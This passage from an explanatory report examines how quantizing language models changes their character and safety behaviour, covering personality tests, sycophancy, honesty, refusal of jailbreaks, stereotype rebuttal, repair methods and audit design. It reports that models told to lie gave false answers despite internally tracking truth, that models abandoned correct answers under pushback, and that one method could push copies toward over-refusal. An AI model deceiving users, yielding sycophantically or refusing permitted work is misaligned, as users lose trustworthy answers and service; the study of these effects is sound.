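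Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, tested six larger models, with 7 to 72 billion weights. They used 60 statements from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which assigns one of 16 types, each made up of one letter from each of four scales, such as T for thinking or F for feeling. Each model had two 4-bit copies, one made with AWQ and one with GPTQ, and one 2-bit copy. The type changed in three of the twelve 4-bit copies and two of the six 2-bit copies. Every change was between ENFJ and ENTJ, so only the thinking–feeling letter changed.

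A Myers-Briggs letter is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A small shift can turn a model that leans 51% towards feeling into a thinking type, while a model that drops from 90% to 60% feeling keeps its letter.

The researchers also told each model to answer as each of the 16 types. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's answers produced the assigned type and how often its copies produced the same type as the original.

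| Version | Assigned type, out of 16 | Same type as the original, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7 | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 9 | 13 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 8 | 13 |
| 2-bit copy | 5 | 11 |

The 4-bit copies followed the instruction to play a personality type at least as well as the originals. The 16-bit models with 70 billion weights or more came out as ENFJ regardless of the type they were assigned, and their quantized copies adopted the assigned type more often. Fu and colleagues describe this as a loss of robustness, but an operator who had assigned the personality might call it an improvement.

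The study always used the model's most probable answer. This removes random variation between runs, so the differences in the table are real for that exact questionnaire. But the study can't show whether those differences are larger than the variation that random sampling or a small change of wording would cause in the original model.

### Style and variety

Another approach is to measure what a model writes instead of what it reports about itself. For *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, Kurtskhalia (2026) collected about 71,000 replies from Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The prompts had many acceptable answers, such as which make of car would suit a particular buyer. Every version answered each prompt 20 times with the same random seeds.

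If $n_b$ of a model's $n$ replies to a prompt recommend brand $b$, the chance that two of them agree is

$$C = \frac{\sum_b n_b(n_b-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the most extreme case, the 16-bit 8B model recommended Tesla 13 times, Renault 3 times, and Nissan and Hyundai twice each, so $C$ was 0.44. The 4-bit copy recommended Tesla all 20 times, so its $C$ was 1. Across all the car prompts, 4-bit quantization raised the chance of agreement in the 8B model by 5.1 percentage points. Kurtskhalia regenerated the 4-bit replies and found a rise of 4.4 points, so the effect did not depend on a single run. But it came from a minority of prompts, and half or more showed no increase.

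The two larger models did not lose variety, but their punctuation changed. The 4-bit copies used 19% more em dashes at 14 billion weights and 12% more at 32 billion. Few users would notice the difference, about one extra dash every 2,000 words, but it shows that a copy's style can change slightly while the content of its answers stays the same. Tests found no increase in stereotyped answers at any size.

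### How a model reacts to repeated rejection

A model's manner is most likely to matter when a conversation goes badly. In August 2026 an independent researcher began a series of experiments on whether quantization changes behaviour that might be relevant to a model's welfare, and published the hypotheses and main measures before collecting the data. The researcher does not claim that the behaviour reflects any experience, but it is evidence about the model's character either way.

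The first experiment compared Qwen3-4B with copies quantized to 8, 4 and 3 bits by round-to-nearest. In 154 scenarios of increasing unpleasantness, the model could use a tool to end the conversation. In 60 others, a user rejected its work six times in a row, and a judge model scored the frustration in its replies from 0 to 10. Every version went through each scenario ten times. The 3-bit copy's perplexity was 28 times the original's, so a rule set in advance excluded it from the main comparison.

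The main measure was how often the model left a conversation by refusing or showing aversion. This rate changed by −1.1 percentage points at 8 bits and −0.4 at 4 bits, neither distinguishable from zero. At 4 bits, however, 31.8% of individual scenarios switched between the model usually leaving and usually staying, compared with the 12.6% expected from random sampling. At 8 bits, the number of switches was consistent with chance. The 4-bit result matches the pattern seen in refusal, where individual outcomes change without a shift in the overall rate.

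The researcher calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 12.7-point change in the leaving rate. Kaya's two shifts in refusal were smaller, at 6.2 and 10.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a change of that size. The estimates for Qwen3-4B are close to zero, which makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

The researcher changed the plan several times after seeing early results. The original plan was to test SmolLM3-3B, which Prasad and Pal had found unusually vulnerable at 4 bits, at the same four precisions to check that the test could detect anything. The researcher instead compared the original model with two 4-bit copies. The software initially rejected all three versions because it wrongly classed sensible repetition of an earlier answer as a malfunction. After the researcher corrected this, the results showed that the leaving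 rate rose by 6.1 points with round-to-nearest, with no detectable rise with AWQ. An audit also found eight harmless scenarios that didn't belong in the main measure, but removing them did not change the conclusions.

These amendments do little to weaken the null result, since the researcher kept the main measure and published each change. They matter more for the secondary findings. SmolLM3's response shows that the test can detect a shift in leaving, but it doesn't validate the frustration scores. To check those scores, the researcher wrote 45 conversations with known levels of frustration and self-criticism, and the judge ranked the frustration levels correctly. The judge failed to recognise a collapse in tone, but the researcher had already excluded the tone score from the main conclusions in the original plan.

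In the second experiment, the researcher trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the original model's internal activations and applied them unchanged to the copies. One probe predicted whether the model would leave, with an AUROC of 0.987 on the original and 0.985 at 4 bits. The other recognised the level of distress in a conversation, and its AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.835. Kadadekar's refusal directions had survived quantization in much the same way.

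The model's behaviour did change, however. In new conversations with repeated rejection, the 4-bit copy's frustration score was 1.36 points higher than the original's, while the 8-bit copy's score barely changed. The 4-bit copy's internal state also moved towards distress and away from the usual assistant persona. Its replies were longer and more repetitive, and after adjusting for this, the increase in frustration was only 0.61 points, which could be due to chance.

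To find out how much of the internal movement came from the copy's own writing, the researcher had every version read identical conversations written by the original. About a quarter of the movement towards distress remained, which was no more than rounding caused along some random directions. About a third of the movement away from the assistant persona remained, which was more than rounding caused along the random directions. Most of the difference therefore seems to build up over the conversation, as each reply becomes part of the text the model reads next, so a single-exchange test would miss most of it.

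The evidence still comes from one small model and one simple quantization method, and the judge was from the same Qwen family as the model. In the first experiment, the 4-bit copy's frustration also seemed to vary more from run to run, but there was no sign of this in the second.

### Sycophancy has hardly been tested

The only direct comparison seems to be a check within *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly, then had a user argue for a wrong answer. They ran each of 36 questions 20 times and varied the instructions about how to reply. The table shows how often the model gave up its correct answer.

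| Instruction | 16-bit, % | 4-bit, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| None, with an irrelevant extra sentence | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Be concise | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Reply with one letter, placed in the objection | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| Reply with one letter, placed in the question | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wording affected the results more than precision did. The largest gap between the versions was 3.3 points, little more than one question out of 36. This is reassuring, but it covers only one 4-bit copy on a test where the model rarely gives in. On free-form questions, the 16-bit version gave up correct answers 32.8% of the time under one of the wordings. The researchers did not run the 4-bit copy on those questions, where a change would have been easier to see.

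Results on refusal can't substitute for the missing results on sycophancy. If quantization pushes a chat model back towards its pre-trained state, as Wee and colleagues suggest, it should weaken refusal. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that giving in to objections is largely absent from pre-trained models and present in every post-trained one, so the same shift should also make the model less sycophantic.

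Two findings suggest that compression could affect sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reduced sycophancy by removing weights selected for their role in it, and the effect carried over to new questions and new kinds of pressure. In sparse models, Hassani and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to particular attention heads and experts. Rounding errors in these components might raise or lower it. But removing carefully chosen weights is very different from rounding all of them, so neither finding predicts how sycophantic an ordinary 4-bit copy will be.

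### Honesty

Researchers have given honesty more attention. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models with 7 to 72 billion weights to judge whether statements were true or false. Most 4-bit copies did nearly as well as their originals. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly at 16 bits, and its two 4-bit copies judged 95.1% and 96.8% correctly. The main exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% in the 4-bit copy made with AWQ but rose slightly in the one made with GPTQ.

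The researchers then told the models to lie. Many gave false answers even though probes of their internal activations could still distinguish true statements from false ones. In the abstract, they describe quantized models as very susceptible to such prompts, but the prompts also worked on the 16-bit originals, so this is not evidence that quantization made the models less honest. The study also did not test whether the models would deceive users without being told to.

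Nobody appears to have checked whether a compressed model makes the same value judgements as its original across varied situations. Comparable tests of sycophancy or character in distilled models also seem to be missing, although distillation retrains the weights and could change character much more than rounding does.

### Character over a long conversation

A 2024 experiment came close to testing whether quantized models lose an assigned personality as a conversation goes on. Researchers assigned traits such as extraversion to four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had them write personal stories over several turns, and examined their questionnaire scores and language. Quantization to 8 and 4 bits made the models' personalities less consistent.

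Large models' character can drift over a long session even without quantization. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 frontier models through long coding sessions and found substantial changes in some models' manner and sense of identity. Software often compacts the earlier text in such sessions, which also saves money. In the study, compaction neither reliably reset the drift nor made it meaningfully worse. To judge whether quantization caused a copy to drift, an operator would therefore need to know how far the original drifts over the same number of turns.

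Cache compression has had no such test. The closest result is in *FlowKV* (2025), where models followed instructions less reliably over several turns as the software compressed more of the cache. An assigned persona is an instruction, so models could plausibly follow it less reliably too.

### How to test whether a copy has the same character

A convincing test would run the original model, an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy through the same multi-turn scenarios, in which a user is frustrated, asks for reassurance or objects to a correct answer. Each version would repeat every scenario many times with ordinary random sampling. The 8-bit copy would show how much a very slight change to the weights alters a conversation, and a second set of runs from the original would show how much conversations vary when the weights stay the same.

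People would then rate the conversations in random order without knowing which version had written them. Suppose they score patience from 1 to 7, and let $X$ be the score of a conversation with the original and $Y$ that of a conversation with the copy in the same scenario. A useful measure of the difference is

$$D = \mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}|X-X'| + \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|\bigr)$$

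where $X'$ and $Y'$ are the scores of second conversations with the same versions. If scores differ by 1.5 points on average between the versions, 1.2 between two runs of the original and 1.0 between two runs of the copy, $D$ is 0.4. It is zero when the scores follow the same distribution, and it rises if the copy becomes either less patient or more erratic.

The sycophancy scenarios should include correct objections as well as mistaken ones. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, when the user named an answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 59.2% of its correct answers and accepted 96.0% of genuine corrections. A copy that gave in less often to both kinds of objection would be more stubborn, but not necessarily less sycophantic.

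Raters could also read two conversations side by side and guess which one came from the original model. If they were right about half the time, the change would probably not matter to users. With 400 pairs from different scenarios, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 57%.

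## Preserving and testing behaviour in a cheaper version

Developers usually test a model's behaviour at full precision, but many people use a cheaper, compressed version. The test results apply to those users only if the two versions behave alike. Whether they do depends on which behaviour is tested and how much the model is compressed.

### When results carry over to a quantized copy

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared versions of larger models than most audits of refusal have used. It tested Qwen3.6-27B at eight precisions, Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that the company Prism ML trained from Qwen3.6-27B. In the main test, each version had to continue 160 article openings that stated a stereotype. A judge model counted a reply as a rebuttal if it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype. The original Qwen rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of its replies and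 the original Gemma in 63.4%.

The table shows the change from the original in percentage points, and which standard checks of refusal and multiple-choice bias worsened by at least 3 points.

| Version | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Standard checks that worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies | 4.0 to 8.5 | −1.1 to +4.4 | −1.5 to +1.5 | None in the one copy checked |
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | None |
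| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | Bias |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | Refusal |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | Bias |

An evaluation of the original would have been a good guide to the copies at 4.0 bits and above, but not to those below 2.8 bits, which failed in different ways. The two Qwen copies often just repeated the opening, while Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often. A second judge found a much smaller rise in Gemma's endorsements, of 5.0 points.

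Even a 4-bit copy may behave differently from the original model. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 10 percentage points less often than the original. Testing one kind of refusal also doesn't show whether another has been preserved. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, but it explicitly declined to continue only 2.9% of the stereotyped articles, compared with 26.1% for the original Qwen.

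### Adding alignment to the quantization objective

Wee and colleagues propose an alternative to the usual objective of keeping a copy's outputs close to the original's. Some existing methods first multiply the weights $W$ and inputs $X$ by a matrix $T$ and its inverse:

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

Without rounding, this changes nothing. With rounding, a well-chosen $T$ reduces the error, for example by spreading a few large values over many numbers.

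Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, chooses $T$ by minimising

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}})_{\text{top}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}})_{\text{diff}}$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most probable. The second pushes it away from the pre-trained model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and pre-trained models differ most. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.75. The sample text is ordinary Wikipedia text, so the method needs no collection of harmful requests.

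The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. Both quantized versions store weights and activations in 4 bits. The researchers built on OSTQuant, an existing method.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| Contrastive method | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

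The new objective recovered about half of OSTQuant's loss on Llama-3.1-8B but only a tenth of it on Qwen2-7B. It took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B on one GPU, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, and doesn't slow the finished model. Average scores on 11 general tasks barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 1.1 points for Llama-2-7B.

The gain on Llama-3.1-8B may be partly luck. The reported SafetyBench scores for other values of $\alpha$ and other numbers of tokens range from 57.0 to 59.7 with no smooth trend. The 60.1 came from the settings that scored highest, so a fresh test would probably show a smaller improvement.

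The second term could also make a copy more cautious than its original. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The pre-trained model gives them 60% and 40%, and the chat model 10% and 90%. If $q$ is the copy's probability of "Sure", the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$0.35 \ln q - 0.6 \ln(1-q)$$

This keeps falling as $q$ drops below the chat model's 10% towards zero. Wee and colleagues state that a simpler version of the loss, with $\alpha = 1$, is lowest when the copy matches the chat model exactly, but the same calculation contradicts that. In practice, $T$ can only alter the effect of rounding, which limits how far the copy moves. Even so, two variants that chose their tokens differently broke down at $\alpha = 1$, with perplexities above 69,000.

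The main results don't include a test with harmless requests, which would show whether this happens. They do include attacks on Qwen2-7B, and these succeeded least often against the contrastive copy. The method also requires the pre-trained model, which some developers don't release, and the researchers tested no model larger than 13 billion weights.

### Patching a copy after quantization

*Q-resafe* repairs a copy that already exists. The researchers give the original and the copy the same prompts and treat the original's reply as the better of the two. They then train the copy to prefer the better replies, changing only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. Each weight $w$ gets the score

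$$I = \left| w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|$$

which estimates how much the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ on the sample replies would change without that weight. The training updates the weights with the highest scores and rounds the updates to the copy's format.

One test used a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat and prompts from ordinary conversations. Harmful requests had succeeded against the original model 0.3% of the time.

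| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests that succeeded, % | GPU-hours | Chat quality (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Patching restored nearly all of the lost refusals, but only after changing more than half of the weights. It also changed the copy in ways that went beyond restoring the original, which scored 6.65 for chat quality. The extra training must have changed the copy's ordinary replies, so an operator who wants the original's character would have to check for it separately. The study measured attacks and usefulness but not over-refusal.

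Most of the damage that the patch repaired may have come from training rather than rounding. The researchers had made this copy with QLoRA, which trains small additions to a quantized model. The same method gave almost the same success rate, 41.7%, with 8-bit weights, which suggests that the training had weakened refusal. The choice of training examples also had a large effect. With AQLM, which also involves fine-tuning, the rate at 4 bits was 18.5% with ten harmless examples and 77.4% with ten harmful ones.

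A variant of the patch needs no training and keeps the most important weights in 16 bits. In one sampling setting, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time on the original model, 42.4% on a 4-bit AWQ copy and 25.0% on a copy with the important weights protected. But if the variant protected 60% of the weights, the study's default share, the copy would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

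### Models trained at low precision

A developer can avoid the mismatch between tested and released versions by doing some of the training at low precision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of two models that the company post-trained with their experts at 4.25 bits per weight. In Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, every benchmark result comes from the 4-bit model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and according to SemiAnalysis, the model's low-precision training began with supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training. According to Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, DeepSeek's V4 models store their experts in 4 bits and most other weights in 8.

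Evaluations of these models apply directly to the files that people download. But without a 16-bit version of the same model for comparison, they can't show how low precision affected behaviour. An earlier release is a poor substitute. For example, K2 Thinking takes up about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for K2 Instruct in 8 bits, but Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that K2 Thinking is also the reasoning variant of K2 Instruct, so a difference in their behaviour could come from either change.

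Researchers have trained such pairs, but so far they have compared only how well the models predict text. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), which used the GPT-OSS-20B design, reports a loss of 3.3350 in 4 bits and 3.3283 in 16 bits, which makes perplexity about 0.7% higher in 4 bits. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports that, for a 16-billion-weight model trained on 160 billion tokens, the loss was 0.29% higher in 8 bits and 0.61% higher in 4. Giving both models in such a pair the same post-training would allow a direct comparison of refusal and character.

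Bonsai is one of the few low-precision models with a behavioural comparison, and it did badly. But Prism ML retrained the whole model, so the loss of rebuttals could come from the new training or from the 1-bit weights. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety. Such training often happens after a model has learned to refuse, and on text that contains few refusals. A developer may get a better result by teaching refusal while the weights are already in 4 bits.

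### What developers disclose

OpenAI tested the GPT-OSS models for disallowed content, resistance to jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, hallucination and bias. On character, it says only that the models have a personality similar to ChatGPT's because their training was similar. The model card has no section comparing the models with 16-bit versions. Moonshot AI describes K2 Thinking's advice as "genuinely human in tone" but gives no measurement of this.

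Companies that repackage other developers' models sometimes disclose less. NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives benchmark scores but lists the testing data and testing properties as undisclosed. For a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NVIDIA does name the sample text, which includes news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and advises deployers to test the model further for their own use.

Users of closed models can't inspect the weights, so they depend on what the developer says about how it runs the models. The replies they get can also change because of faults rather than deliberate savings. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which described faults that had made Claude's replies worse in the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst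 hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third sometimes made the software exclude the most probable next token.

Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but the third fault involved an approximate method for quickly finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The company's evaluations had missed the problems that users were reporting, so testing before release is not enough. An operator can catch some faults by regularly sending a fixed set of prompts to the live service.

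### Whether audits should cover the version shipped

In an article for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version of the model that was tested. This matters under laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, where developers rely on documented evaluations, because a developer could evaluate a model at full precision and then release a much smaller copy. Ferrara wants evaluators to state the precision and configuration they used, and to test open-ended writing in several languages.

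The first request takes little effort to meet and is hard to object to. Ferrara's benchmark also shows that the usual labels are too imprecise to satisfy it, since two copies labelled "3-bit" used 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. Those labels made the copies look more compressed than they were, while the article describes labels that make copies look less compressed than they are. A measured figure would help in either case.

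The evidence for retesting every copy is weaker. In the article, the share of answers with unprompted stereotypes stayed between 24% and 27% across the compression levels. In the benchmark, no copy failed on open-ended writing while passing every standard check, as Ferrara's definition requires. The 2.79-bit Qwen came closest, passing the checks even though a quarter of its article replies only repeated the prompt.

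Cost is the obvious objection to a general duty to retest. Ferrara's study used 457 hours on a data-centre graphics chip, 26 of them for the refusal and multiple-choice checks. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is $457, which a developer could easily afford for one release. But five weight formats, three cache settings and two serving programs make 30 combinations, and people have to check the judges' labels. A duty on developers would also not cover the many copies that third parties make.

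A workable rule would require developers to name the configuration they tested and to test the versions they release or serve themselves. For other copies, a quick screen such as Kadadekar's check of how refusals begin could help decide which need a full test.

### A practical test

An operator can adapt Kaya's paired design by giving both versions identical prompts and running the cheaper one with the model file, software, cache settings and system prompt that users will get. If the cheaper version behaves differently, changing one of these at a time will show which is responsible.

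The prompts should include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, written both plainly and in the style of jailbreaks. Each of Kaya's two shifts appeared in only one kind of test, so a single list of prompts could miss a shift. An 8-bit copy should answer the same prompts, to show how many labels change when the weights have barely changed.

The operator then decides how large a shift would matter, before looking at any results. The threshold might be 5 percentage points, for example. A reasonable guess for churn is 18%, based on Kaya's two shifts. The operator would then need about 560 harmful requests to detect a true 5-point shift, according to the earlier formula for paired prompts.

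Failing to detect a shift doesn't show that there is none. To conclude that any shift is smaller than 5 points, the whole 90% interval around the measured shift should lie between −5 and +5. With churn $c$ and $N$ prompts, the interval is roughly

$$\text{shift} \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}}$$

With 620 prompts, the confidence interval extends 2.8 points each way, so the copy passes if its measured shift is at most 2.2 points. A copy with no true shift would pass about 80% of the time, but one with a true shift of 2 points would pass only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,240 prompts. The harmless requests need a similar calculation. Sampling several replies to each prompt makes the estimate less noisy but can't replace additional prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike.

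Errors by the judge can hide a shift. If it recognises a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{measured shift} = (s-f) \times \text{true shift}$$

If a judge catches half of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it will measure a 10-point shift in the rate of harmful replies as 4.7 points. This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions, which may not hold when compression changes how a model writes. In Ferrara's study, one judge classed 134 replies as endorsements when they only repeated the stereotyped opening, while the other judge classed none that way. People should therefore read a sample of replies from each version without knowing which is which, including some that the judge scored the same for both versions. Garbled and repeated text should have its own category.

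If a copy fails, the operator can use more bits, try another format or apply one of the repairs. For a compressed cache, storing the most sensitive layers in 16 bits may be enough. Each new attempt needs to be tested on fresh prompts, because the prompts used to choose the best of several copies will usually make it look better than it is. Chance can also make a copy look worse, as may have happened when Kaya first tested Qwen3-4B on jailbreak prompts.
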